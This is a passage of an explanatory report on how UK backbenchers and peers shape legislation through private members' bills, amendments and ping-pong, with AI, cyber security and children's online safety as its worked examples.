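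These bills get about 65 hours each session, spread over 13 Fridays, according to the Hansard Society (2024). An order reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 8th June 2026* (2026) schedules the current session's Fridays from 4 September 2026 to 19 March 2027. Ballot bills have priority on the first seven. On the other six, the bills that have advanced furthest go first, so a bill that misses its chance in the autumn rarely catches up.

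Debate on a Friday runs from 9.30 am to 2.30 pm. Opponents can keep talking until time runs out. At least 100 MPs must vote to end the debate sooner, but most MPs spend Fridays in their constituencies. At 2.30 a clerk reads out the titles of the bills the House has not reached. Each can still get its second reading without a debate unless a single MP calls out "Object". On 4 July 2025 objections stopped bills on abusive lawsuits and on ticket sales, among others, and each sponsor had to name another Friday. The official record in Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) attributes the objections only to "Hon. Members". Government whips often object when ministers dislike a bill.

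Ministers can also block a bill that would cost public money, because only a minister can propose the money resolution it needs. In the 2017–19 session they refused to propose one for a bill on constituency boundaries from Afzal Khan, a Labour MP, even though the bill had already passed its second reading.

The Commons had 28 private members' bills queued for Friday 4 December 2026, and 17 of them belonged to one MP, the Conservative Christopher Chope, according to UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026).

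Seven private members' bills became law in the 2019–21 session, 13 in 2021–22 and 24 in 2022–23. Most were ballot bills. UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bill (Presentation Bill)* says that presentation bills "rarely become law". Late in the 2024–26 session, 99 of them had got no further than their introduction, according to Parallel Parliament's *Presentation Bills (PMBs) currently before Parliament*. Parallel Parliament's *Ballot Bills (PMBs) currently before Parliament* lists 13 ballot bills at the same stage, though MPs introduce far fewer of those. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] 2024-26* calls Lords bills "extremely unlikely to become law", because they generally need to pass their second reading in the Commons without a debate.

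Many of the successful bills are "handouts", which a department drafts and gives to a friendly MP, so these figures don't measure backbenchers' power to overcome a government. A bill can pass against ministers' wishes only if MPs first take control of the timetable. They did so twice in 2019, when Yvette Cooper and Hilary Benn each got a law passed requiring the prime minister to seek a delay to Brexit. Both were presentation bills, but they passed because the government had lost its majority on the issue.

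### Congress and the European Parliament

Any member of Congress can introduce as many bills as they like. Members introduced about 16,000 in the 2023–25 Congress, and 274 of them, fewer than 2 per cent, became law. That rate doesn't count bills that were enacted as part of another member's bill, as at least 11 of Don Bacon's were.

In the House, a member can use a discharge petition to try to free a bill that a committee or the leadership is blocking. The bill must have been in committee for at least 30 legislative days. If 218 members then sign, the House has to vote on whether to take it up. In November 2025 Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, reached 218 signatures on a petition for a bill requiring the Justice Department to release its files on Jeffrey Epstein. Only four Republicans signed, but once a vote was unavoidable, the House passed the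 bill 427 to 1. It became law a week after the last signature.

But a petition can't make the Senate act. In January 2026 the House used one to pass an extension of health insurance subsidies by 230 votes to 196, but the Senate did not pass it.

A senator can ask for unanimous consent to bypass the usual wait for a bill, but a single colleague can refuse, much as a single MP can block a bill on a Friday. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried this unsuccessfully in September 2026 with his AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" bill, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

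Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, MEPs have to ask the European Commission to propose a law. An MEP can draft the request, but a committee must approve it, and then a majority of all members, currently 361 of 720, must vote for it.

Parliament made such a request in October 2020, when it voted by 626 to 25 for EU rules on who pays when an AI system causes harm. The rapporteur, the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss, attached a complete draft regulation. The Commission proposed a narrower law in 2022, but in February 2025 it announced it would withdraw it because it saw no prospect of agreement. On the day of the 2020 vote, Parliament also asked for rules on AI ethics. The Commission proposed the AI Act six months later, but it had promised AI legislation before Parliament asked.

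### Bills that governments adopted

The Computer Misuse Act 1990, still Britain's main law against hacking, began as a private member's bill. In the mid-1980s Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold broke into Prestel, an early online service run by British Telecom, and reached the Duke of Edinburgh's mailbox. Prosecutors charged them with forgery because no law dealt with hacking. An appeal court quashed their convictions, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld that decision in 1988.

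Emma Nicholson, a Conservative MP, introduced an anti-hacking bill in 1989, but it did not pass. That October the Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law, recommended new offences. Ministers supported the idea but had not found time for it in their own programme. Michael Colvin, another Conservative backbencher, won a place in the ballot for private members' bills and used it to introduce a bill based largely on the Law Commission's work. It became law in June 1990 with the government's help. It made unauthorised access to a computer a crime, with heavier penalties for people who broke in to commit another offence or who deliberately altered data.

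The government already supported a hacking law but lacked parliamentary time for it, which Colvin provided. Without him, the law would probably have come later. A backbencher with a high place in the ballot can do the same for any proposal that a department likes but has not made a priority.

The government can also take over a bill after it fails. In June 2018 Wera Hobhouse, a Liberal Democrat, tried to outlaw "upskirting", taking photographs under someone's clothing without consent. Chope blocked her bill by calling out "Object", and later said he opposed passing laws without debate. The public reaction was so strong that ministers introduced their own bill within a week, and it became law in February 2019. The government had already said it supported Hobhouse's bill, so the objection probably delayed the law by a few months and made upskirting far better known.

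#### Baroness Owen and sexually explicit deepfakes

In September 2024 Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill against sexually explicit deepfakes, realistic fake images or videos that are now usually made with AI. Sharing one without the consent of the person shown was already a crime in England and Wales, but making one was not. Her bill covered making them and asking someone else to make them.

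Labour's manifesto had promised to ban the creation of these images. When the Lords debated Owen's bill in December 2024, ministers agreed with its aim but wanted to legislate themselves. In January 2025 they said they would include an offence in their forthcoming Crime and Policing Bill.

Owen found a faster route by proposing to add the offences to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was already in the Lords. Ministers agreed to put the ban in that bill, which became law in June 2025 after a long dispute about copyright. The new offence covers both creating an image and requesting one. It depends on whether the person depicted consented, so prosecutors don't have to prove a motive. The Conservative government's earlier version, proposed in April 2024, would have required proof that the creator wanted sexual gratification or meant to cause alarm, distress or humiliation.

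She therefore influenced the timing and wording of the ban. Labour would probably have banned the images eventually, but peers and MPs were still arguing over the Crime and Policing Bill in April 2026, ten months after the Data Act passed. Ministers did not bring the Data Act's offence into force until February 2026. By then Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had caused a scandal by producing sexualised images of real women.

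### Lord Holmes's AI bill

Lord Holmes, whose questions about the missing AI bill appear above, introduced his own Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill on 22 November 2023. It would have set up an AI Authority to check that existing regulators were dealing with AI and to find gaps between them. Companies that developed or used AI would have had to appoint a responsible officer, and those that trained it would have had to give the Authority a record of the third-party data they used.

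Peers debated the bill's principles on 22 March 2024. Holmes told them it was "time to legislate and to lead", according to Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024). The Conservative government preferred to leave AI to existing regulators. Nobody proposed amendments, so the bill skipped its committee stage and passed the Lords on 10 May, as the dates in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* show. Twelve days later Rishi Sunak called an election, and the bill lapsed before MPs considered it.

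At the bill's last stage in the Lords, Holmes thanked the Labour and Liberal Democrat front benches for supporting "all the principles set out in the Bill", according to Parallel Parliament's *Third Reading* (2024). Labour took office two months later and did not adopt the bill. Holmes reintroduced it on 4 March 2025, but UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) records only its first reading, a formality without debate. It lapsed when the session ended in spring 2026.

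Labour's manifesto made its promises on deepfakes and on powerful AI models in the same sentence. Owen wanted a single criminal offence, which ministers could add to a bill already going through Parliament. Holmes's bill proposed a new public body and duties for a whole industry, so a government that agreed would have needed its own bill, a budget and an answer to objections from several departments. His bill gave other members a concrete proposal to discuss but has not changed policy.

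### The Artificial Superintelligence Bill

Alex Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September 2026 under the ten minute rule (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). An MP needs only a title and a brief statement of purpose at that stage, so the best guide to what Sobel wants is the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the full draft published by ControlAI, the campaign group behind it. ControlAI wrote the draft with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*).

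Under the draft, an AI system would count as superintelligence if it could seriously damage national security because it was able to overcome or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who deliberately or recklessly developed such a system could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would normally have to order the model destroyed.

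Because nobody could safely wait for such a system to exist before prosecuting its makers, much of the draft deals with what it calls precursors:

- **Computing power:** the government could require large suppliers to record who uses their AI chips, how much and for what purpose.
- **Dangerous skills:** developers would have to take precautions against improving a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people, acquire money or develop high-risk technologies such as biological weapons, where it could do so without meaningful human control.
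- **Automated AI research:** it would be a crime to work on enabling AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy", with the same penalties as for developing superintelligence. A system would have that autonomy if it shaped the goals or methods of the research and no person had approved them before each important stage.

Inspectors could enter business premises and test models. The home secretary could order a developer to stop work for up to six months, and renew the order, even if the developer had broken no law. Abroad, the government would have to seek a treaty banning superintelligence and hold at least one ministerial meeting on the subject every six months.

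The treaty matters because a British ban would have limited reach. The draft does not cover work done wholly outside the UK, where most of the leading AI companies do theirs. It would apply to research in Britain by a company such as Google DeepMind, but the company could move that research abroad. Supporters accept these limits and describe the ban as a first step towards an international agreement.

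On the day Sobel introduced the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support it but were "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks.

Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on Friday 13 November, and UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed it 12th of 28 on the day's agenda. First was a bill on homes and planning from Andrew George, a Liberal Democrat who had come fourth in the ballot. With 11 bills ahead of it and five hours for all of them, Sobel's had almost no chance of a debate. It could have advanced at 2.30 only if every MP present had let it through, including the whips of a government that opposed it. It almost certainly made no progress, and it was not on the list for 4 December. The Commons has seven more Fridays for private members' bills this session, but on six of them his bill would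 be behind any that had already passed second reading.

### Frontier AI bills in Congress

Two weeks after Sobel, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill with a similar aim. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw any AI system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

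Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. But Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass, because the Republican-controlled Congress had struggled to agree on much milder rules and the president resisted more oversight.

Critics also object to the bill's scope. It would ban systems with "precursor" traits as well as superintelligence itself, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has those traits. Supporters see an early limit as the bill's purpose, because a ban that applied only to a finished superintelligence might come too late. But they would then have to defend restricting products people already use, which is much harder than opposing a machine that could destroy humanity.

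Three other proposals would regulate frontier AI without banning superintelligence outright. As of 4 December 2026, none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would leave stronger state laws in place.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would not set binding federal safety standards.
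- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act** would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways the developers did not intend. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

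The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that Transformer describes as having a Republican backer, but it is still a discussion draft. Every bill that has not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text the following day but will have to start the process over.

### Are these bills more than gestures?

MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) says members often propose private members' bills to raise awareness, when the bills have little chance of becoming law. Sobel also emphasised attention when he argued that his bill would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". Critics say that an MP who introduces a campaign group's text lends it Parliament's authority.

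Campaigners' involvement is a weak objection by itself. Backbenchers have no government lawyers to draft for them, and the ten highest-placed MPs in the ballot can claim £200 towards drafting costs, a sum the Commons set in 1971. If outsiders could not help, only ministers and MPs with handout bills could produce a usable text. Sobel also did not hide where his text came from.

A more serious problem is that nobody has tested such a text the way a department tests a government bill. ControlAI's draft has several faulty cross-references. For example, its penalty for ignoring safety precautions refers to a subsection about the minister's duty to review them instead of the one that creates the offence. Officials could correct that in minutes, but they would need far longer to work out which ordinary improvements in a model would count as a "material" gain in a dangerous skill. The draft leaves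 much of that question to regulations ministers would write later.

Supporters reply that a failed bill can supply text for a later government law. This has happened with narrow proposals, and Owen's is the clearest technology case. But ministers already agreed with the aim on hacking, upskirting and deepfakes. There is much less evidence that this works when the government does not want the law.

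Sobel's bill shows how easily a member's bill can be given too much credit. A month after he introduced it, the government proposed powers to inspect AI companies and test their systems, and ControlAI's draft contains similar powers. But ministers were already considering narrower measures on the day of his speech, and that summer's incidents with AI agents gave them a strong reason to act. The bill's supporters would have a stronger claim to have influenced the government if one of its clauses followed the bill's wording.

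Supporters of a ban could make reuse more likely by separating the parts a government might accept. Casar has started to do this. Reason reported that in November he called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) a priority for the next Congress. ControlAI's clause on automated research deals with much the same subject, and a British minister could adopt it without accepting the rest of the bill.

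## Amending government bills at Westminster

Most private members' bills fail for lack of time in the Commons. A government bill already has time set aside and ministers who want it to pass, so a member who gets an amendment into one avoids that problem. But the amendment has to fit a bill that ministers designed for their own purposes.

### From drafting to decision

A member who wants to propose an amendment usually starts with the clerks in the Public Bill Office. They help with the wording and advise whether the amendment is within the bill's scope, meaning relevant to what the bill already does. In the Commons, the chair won't call an amendment outside that scope. The Lords has a similar rule, but no chair enforces it, so the House decides doubtful cases.

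Scope can lead to odd drafting. In March 2020 a group of rebel Conservative MPs wanted to remove equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese company, from Britain's 5G mobile networks. They used a bill meant to help broadband companies reach flats whose landlords ignored their letters. Their amendment would have required companies using the bill to stop buying from "high-risk vendors" such as Huawei after 31 December 2022 (Parallel Parliament, *Consideration of Bill, as amended in the Public Bill Committee*, 2020). Bob Seely, one of the rebels, said afterwards that the bill "was not even the right vehicle" (Isle of Wight Radio, 2020).

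Members can propose amendments at several stages. The figures below come from the 12 bills that Russell and colleagues studied and include the government's own amendments.

| Stage | Who can propose a change | Proposed | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons committee | MPs on the committee | 1,200 | 160 |
| Commons report | Any MP, but the Speaker selects | 579 | 144 |
| Lords committee | Any peer | 1,496 | 116 |
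| Lords report | Any peer | 809 | 331 |
| Lords third reading | Any peer, mainly to tidy up or keep promises | 79 | 51 |
| Ping-pong | Either House, on points still in dispute | 198 | 162 |

A Commons bill committee usually has about 17 MPs, with seats shared in proportion to party strength. Only they can move amendments or vote there, so any other MP needs an ally on the committee. At report stage the whole House considers the bill, and the Speaker chooses which amendments it will debate. The Speaker doesn't give reasons, but support from several parties helps. The programme motion can cut the debate short. When time runs out, MPs vote on the government's amendments and any others the chair picks, and the rest fall.

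Nobody selects which amendments are debated in the Lords. A peer who withdraws an amendment in committee to negotiate with the minister can force a vote at report stage if the talks fail. In committee, peers rejected only seven of the 1,496 amendments and left 1,373 undecided, mostly because their sponsors withdrew them or never moved them.

A probing amendment is one that a member tables only to get an explanation, and it need not make sense as law. Members often propose changing "may" to "must" and ask why the minister wants a choice. If the answer is poor, the member can come back at report stage with a version meant to pass.

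A select committee report can strengthen the case for an amendment. Of 117 substantive government amendments that responded to parliamentary pressure, Russell traced at least 50 partly to a select committee's recommendation.

### Ping-pong, money and double insistence

During ping-pong, each House can accept the other's change, reject it or offer an alternative, known as an amendment in lieu. If one House insists on its amendment, the other insists on rejecting it and neither offers an alternative, the bill fails through what is called double insistence. In November 1998 the Houses reached deadlock over the voting system for European elections, and the government lost its bill. Ministers brought it back and used the Parliament Acts to pass it two months later. They can't always do this so quickly, and when a bill fails, its popular clauses are lost along with the disputed one. Governments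 therefore nearly always offer peers a concession.

Ministers have a stronger position when a Lords amendment would cost money. The Speaker tells MPs which amendments engage financial privilege, and MPs can waive the privilege by accepting them. If they reject one, they can give privilege as their only reason, and by convention peers then stop insisting on it. Ministers used this tactic in the 2025 dispute over AI and copyright. On 9 March 2026 the chair named seven amendments to a schools bill that engaged privilege, including a social media ban for under-16s, according to Parallel Parliament's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026). Ministers offered an alternative to the ban, so peers could keep arguing about the policy.

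### When the detail is in regulations

An amendment can only change what is in the bill, and technology bills often leave the important choices to later regulations. Ministers make these regulations through statutory instruments. Some instruments need approval from both Houses, while others take effect unless either House objects, normally within 40 days. Members can normally only accept or reject an instrument as a whole.

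Parliament rarely rejects statutory instruments, and the Commons last did so in 1979. The Parliament Acts do not cover them, so the Lords can veto them outright, but most peers are reluctant to do so. On 4 February 2026, peers voted by 295 to 62 against a Green peer's attempt to block new protest regulations, according to UK Parliament's *Public Order Act 2023* (2026). When peers delayed cuts to tax credits in 2015, ministers dropped the cuts but also ordered a review, which recommended letting the Commons override the Lords on statutory instruments.

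The schools bill became the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026*, which lets ministers decide which online services to restrict, for children of which ages, and how. The law firm Reed Smith warned companies that ministers could now impose far-reaching requirements without a new Act. Regulations under this power can also amend other Acts. Peers tried to make the power to amend other Acts expire after two years, but the limit was dropped when the Commons and Lords exchanged amendments.

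Members who care about the detail therefore need to get it into the original bill. They can add a definition or a deadline, require both Houses to approve the regulations, or set a date when the power to make them expires. Ministers can reasonably resist too much detail, because a list of dangerous features may be out of date within a year.

### How many rebels it takes

A government's majority, *M*, is the number of votes on its side minus the number against it. An MP who switches sides takes a vote from the government and gives one to its opponents, so the margin falls by two. An MP who abstains reduces it by one. If *s* government MPs switch and *a* abstain:

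margin = *M* − 2*s* − *a*

Without abstentions, the government loses when slightly more than *M*/2 of its members switch. For Labour's working majority of 167, that means 84 MPs.

The Huawei vote of 10 March 2020 shows how attendance can change the number of rebels needed to defeat a government. Boris Johnson had won a majority of 80 seats three months earlier, but his working majority was 87, according to The Spectator, because some members never vote. On paper, 44 Conservatives switching sides would have beaten him. The Irish Times' *Boris Johnson survives backbench rebellion on Huawei’s 5G role* counted 38 rebels, which should have cut his margin by 76, to 11, but he won by 24, with 306 votes to 282.

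Johnson did better because more of his opponents were absent. If all 38 rebels voted for the amendment, the result would have been 344 to 244 had they stayed loyal. That gave him an effective majority of 100, so 51 of his MPs had to switch sides for the amendment to pass, 13 more than did. Twelve more would have produced a tie, and by custom the Speaker would then have voted to leave the bill unchanged.

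The rebellion held the government to a 24-vote win. Newspapers often described this as a cut in its majority of 80, but that figure counts seats, not votes cast. A rebel organiser needs to know which MPs will be there to vote, including those in opposition. Ministers do the same calculation and may concede before the vote if they think they might lose.

### Who got Huawei removed?

In January 2020 the government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of the 5G network. By 4 March a minister was promising to "work to move towards no involvement of high-risk vendors". The rebel leader Iain Duncan Smith quoted this promise in the debate six days later (Parallel Parliament, *Telecommunications Infrastructure (Leasehold Property) Bill Debate*, 2020). The minister had set no deadline, and the rebels kept up their opposition. Fortune (2020) reported that they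 were still unpersuaded in April.

On 15 May the United States restricted Huawei's access to products based on American chip technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its advice, and on 14 July the culture secretary, Oliver Dowden, announced that operators must not buy Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December and must remove all of it from their networks by the end of 2027. The Canary reported that he put the cost at up to £2 billion and the delay to 5G at two to three years, and that Conservative backbenchers had wanted faster removal.

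When an MP asked Dowden what had changed since January, he replied that "the new fact was the US sanctions", according to Parallel Parliament's *UK Telecommunications* (2020). Ministers have an interest in saying that they followed expert advice and didn't give in to their own backbenchers, but the rest of the evidence mostly supports him. The government kept its policy after winning the March vote and changed it two months after the sanctions. The security centre also had a technical reason to reconsider, because the sanctions would force Huawei to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts. The law firm Baker McKenzie quotes the centre's advice that the sanctions made Huawei very unlikely to be able to keep using American technology.

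The rebels still had some influence. Ministers needed a new law to control high-risk suppliers, and after March they knew that a bill allowing Huawei to stay might fail. That risk made it harder for them to respond to the sanctions with only a small policy change. But the 2027 deadline was five years later than the one the rebels had proposed, so the sanctions probably explain most of the decision.

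The later law, the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, let ministers order operators to remove the equipment, and they did so in October 2022. Peers had also wanted an annual report on efforts to find alternative suppliers. MPs rejected that by 276 votes to 161, according to City AM's *MPs reject change to telecom security law*.

### Concessions from weakest to strongest

A minister who wants to end a dispute can usually choose from five kinds of concession.

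| Concession | What the minister gives | If nothing follows |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial assurance | A statement in the chamber | Members can quote it, but it has no legal force |
| Consultation | A promise to seek views before deciding | The minister can still choose to do nothing |
| Duty to report | A statement to Parliament by a set date | Members get an explanation, but perhaps no action |
| Power to regulate ("may") | The means to act without another bill | The minister can leave it unused |
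| Duty to regulate ("must") | A legal obligation to make rules | Someone can ask a court to enforce it |

This order is only a guide. An exact assurance from a minister who means it can be more useful than a vague legal duty. A duty without a deadline can go unfulfilled, as happened with the promised law on caste discrimination. In 2017 Parliament passed an Act requiring pornography sites to check users' ages, but ministers never brought that part into force and abandoned it two years later. A member who is offered a duty should therefore ask who must act, what they must do and by when.

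#### The children's code

The government's Data Protection Bill of 2017 set 13 as the age at which children could agree to online services using their data, but it had no rules on how companies should design services for children. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer and former film director, proposed a code of design standards. She built support across the parties, and ministers backed a version of her amendment at report stage in the Lords.

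The Data Protection Act 2018 required the Information Commissioner, the independent privacy regulator, to write the code and submit it within 18 months. The code covers services that children are likely to use, even if those services are meant for adults. Its 15 standards include strong privacy settings by default and location tracking switched off. The code took effect in September 2020, and companies had a year to comply.

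Shortly before that year ended, Instagram made new accounts for under-16s private by default, YouTube turned off autoplay for teenagers and TikTok stopped sending them notifications late in the evening. American politicians were also pressing these companies, so the code may not explain every change. The law itself is much easier to attribute to Kidron. In an April 2026 debate published by Westminster Brief (2026), Lord Clement-Jones credited her with getting the code "on to the statute book". The law gave the duty to a regulator and set a deadline, so carrying it out did not depend on later ministers sharing her enthusiasm.

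#### Criminal liability for managers

In January 2023 the Conservative MPs Miriam Cates and Bill Cash proposed amending the Online Safety Bill to introduce prison sentences for senior managers whose companies failed to protect children online. Nearly 50 Conservatives signed the amendment, and Labour supported it. The government had a working majority of just under 70, so it could have lost the vote if about 35 of its MPs had backed the amendment.

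Ministers gave way the evening before the debate. They promised to add an offence when the bill reached the Lords, and the rebels withdrew their amendment. The MPs got a change in the law without a vote. The reason is unusually clear, because the government had opposed broader liability for managers until its own backbenchers had enough votes to impose it.

The offence in the final Act is narrower than the one the rebels proposed. Ofcom, the communications regulator, must first order a company to meet certain child-safety duties. A manager can face up to two years in prison if the company disobeys and the manager is personally at fault. A concession like this can also make later changes harder to win. In April 2026 a minister cited the Act's existing offences for managers as a reason to reject new ones proposed by Kidron, according to Parallel Parliament's *Commons Reasons and Amendments*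 (2026).

### Social media and under-16s

In January 2026 Lord Nash, a Conservative former schools minister, asked peers to add a social media ban for under-16s to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill. Ministers would have had 12 months to make platforms enforce it with "highly effective" age checks. Labour, Liberal Democrat and crossbench peers co-signed his amendment, which passed by 261 votes to 150 on 21 January, according to UK Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026).

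Arab News' *UK upper house approves social media ban for under-16s* reported that Downing Street had said beforehand it would not accept the amendment, though more than 60 Labour MPs wanted a ban. Ministers opened a consultation on 2 March. A week later MPs rejected the ban by 307 to 173 and gave ministers a power to restrict children's access, according to Newswav. Peers insisted on the ban on 25 March by 266 votes to 141 (The Independent's *House of Lords backs UK social media ban for under-16s* (2026)). The Commons responded by adding a duty to report progress within six months.

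Nash then changed tactics. On 20 April, peers dropped the original ban, accepted the government's power and added a duty to use it for under-16s, according to the amendment texts in UK Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill*. This let them keep pressing the issue without risking double insistence on the old amendment. MPs rejected the new version two days later by 260 to 161, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026).

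By Monday 27 April the session had only days left. Baroness Smith of Malvern, the minister in the Lords, offered to change "may" to "must", but the timetable gave ministers up to 36 months to produce regulations. Peers insisted on their own version by 316 votes to 165. That evening ministers cut the maximum to 21 months: three for a progress report, 12 for the regulations and six more in exceptional circumstances. MPs approved the new offer by 272 to 64, according to Digital Watch's *UK House of Commons backs amendments in lieu on Children’s Wellbeing Bill*. If MPs had rejected the peers' version again without offering an alternative, double insistence could have killed the whole bill.

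The vote probably helped shorten the timetable, but ministers may have had the concession ready. Smith had hinted before the vote that colleagues in the Commons would "have more to say on timings".

The new duty required ministers to make whatever rules they considered appropriate after the consultation, but it still did not mention the age of 16. However, Olivia Bailey, an education minister, assured MPs that "under any outcome" the government would impose some form of restriction for under-16s, according to Parallel Parliament's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate* (2026). Nash accepted the assurance the next day and said peers would hold the government to it. The Liberal Democrats wanted a shorter deadline, but without Conservative support they lost by 181 votes to 91, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Lords agree amendment requiring under-16 social media restrictions*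 (2026). The bill became law on 29 April.

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a ban on 15 June. His successor's government said on 7 December that it would lay the regulations before Parliament the next day, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026).

| | Peers' version of 20 April | *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* | Government's decision |
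|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Under 16 | Ministers choose | Under 16 |
| Restriction | Age checks for chosen services or features | Whatever ministers consider appropriate | No accounts on most large social media platforms |
| Draft regulations | By late December 2026 | By July 2027, or January 2028 with the extension | December 2026 |
| In force | By late April 2027 | No deadline | 26 May 2027, if both Houses approve |

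Nash therefore got almost everything he had asked for, about four weeks later than he wanted. The government expects the ban to cover YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, X and several others, but Ofcom won't publish the final list until May. A platform can avoid the ban by removing features such as an endless feed. Ofcom could fine companies that break the rules up to £18 million or 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Self, 2026, *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027*). The Liberal Democrats complained that children could still scroll without an account, and ministers have promised more regulations by May to deal with that.

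The legal duty and its deadline came almost entirely from peers' pressure, because ministers strengthened their offer each time the Lords defeated them. The ban is harder to credit to peers. The Act also allowed milder measures, such as a time limit, and ministers chose a ban only after the consultation. The consultation drew more than 116,000 responses, and nine in ten parents supported a ban, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026). Australia had introduced its own ban in December 2025, and many Labour MPs wanted to copy it. In March a Los Angeles jury had found that Meta and Google designed addictive products that harmed a young user.

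Laura Trott, the Conservative education spokesperson, said her party had to "drag" the government into acting. That fairly describes the spring, when ministers resisted a firm commitment until the last days of the session, but it doesn't explain why they then acted faster than the Act required. The peers probably brought the decision forward and made it harder to avoid, but public opinion and Labour's own MPs might well have produced a ban without them.

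### Should unelected peers direct policy?

Baroness Smith raised this objection on 27 April. She pointed out that the bill was in its third round of ping-pong, past the point where the Conservative leader in the Lords generally thought the unelected House should give way. The January vote supports her case. Of the 261 peers who backed the ban, 170 were Conservatives, whose party voters had removed from office 18 months earlier. Those 170 were enough to outvote the government on their own.

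Peers can't make law by themselves. MPs approved every word of the final Act and could have refused all of Nash's demands. The Salisbury convention leaves peers free to propose ordinary amendments, and in this case the Lords gave MPs several chances to vote on an idea that had support in the governing party. Backbenchers could not easily have arranged those votes themselves.

But MPs made that choice under pressure, because if the bill had died, ministers would also have lost its measures on child protection, school uniform costs and breakfast clubs. Last-minute deals also get little examination. Rights for Children, which campaigned against the new powers, complained that Parliament does not scrutinise amendments added during ping-pong in the same way as other amendments. One peer who opposed the ban asked what the consultation was for if ministers had already promised restrictions.

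The objection is strongest when peers keep insisting on a particular policy that MPs have repeatedly rejected. It is much weaker when peers ask for a deadline, a report or a decision, because elected ministers still choose the policy. Nash began with a fixed ban but settled for a duty that left the choice to ministers, who chose the ban seven weeks later.

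## Two House of Lords campaigns on AI: copyright in 2025 and cyber security in 2026

In 2025 Baroness Kidron, the crossbench peer behind the children's code, tried to make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on. Peers backed her and defeated the government five times, but she did not get the disclosure duty she wanted. In 2026 members of both Houses tried to add an emergency shutdown power over AI to a cyber security bill. Ministers refused, then added their own AI clause.

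### Copyright and the data bill

Companies train AI models on huge collections of text, images and music, much of it copied from the web. British law generally requires the owner's permission to copy a protected work, with an exception for non-commercial research. But developers rarely publish a list of what they have copied, so a novelist or photographer who suspects a company of copying their work has little evidence to take to court.

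In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on four options, which the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025) summarises. Ministers could leave the law alone, require a licence in every case, let developers copy freely, or let them copy unless the owner had opted out. The government preferred the opt-out, with some transparency rules. Kidron argued that this would make owners work to protect property that was already theirs. She wanted to keep the existing law and force developers to disclose enough for owners to enforce it.

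She chose the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which had started in the Lords in October 2024. It dealt with data protection and digital identity, and ministers had not meant it to cover AI training. On 28 January 2025 peers voted by 145 to 126 to add her new clauses. These would have required companies running AI models or web crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to comply with British copyright law, identify their crawlers and disclose the material they had collected. A regulator would have enforced these duties.

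Ministers objected mainly because they did not want to settle one part of copyright law in a data bill while they were still consulting on the whole subject. Developers also had a practical objection. A company that has copied billions of web pages can't easily say whose work is on them, because copyright arises automatically and there is no complete register of owners. The EU's AI Act avoids some of this problem by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training material, which is easier to produce than a list of works but less useful to an individual owner.

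#### Five defeats in just over four months

The Commons removed Kidron's clauses. Ministers instead offered to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within 12 months, and MPs put that promise into the bill. Kidron then proposed a series of replacements.

| Date in 2025 | What peers voted for | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Duties on AI developers and crawler operators, written into the bill | 145 to 126 |
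| 12 May | A requirement that ministers make regulations on disclosure | 272 to 125 |
| 19 May | A similar requirement, with enforcement left to ministers | 287 to 118 |
| 2 June | A draft bill on disclosure | 242 to 116 |
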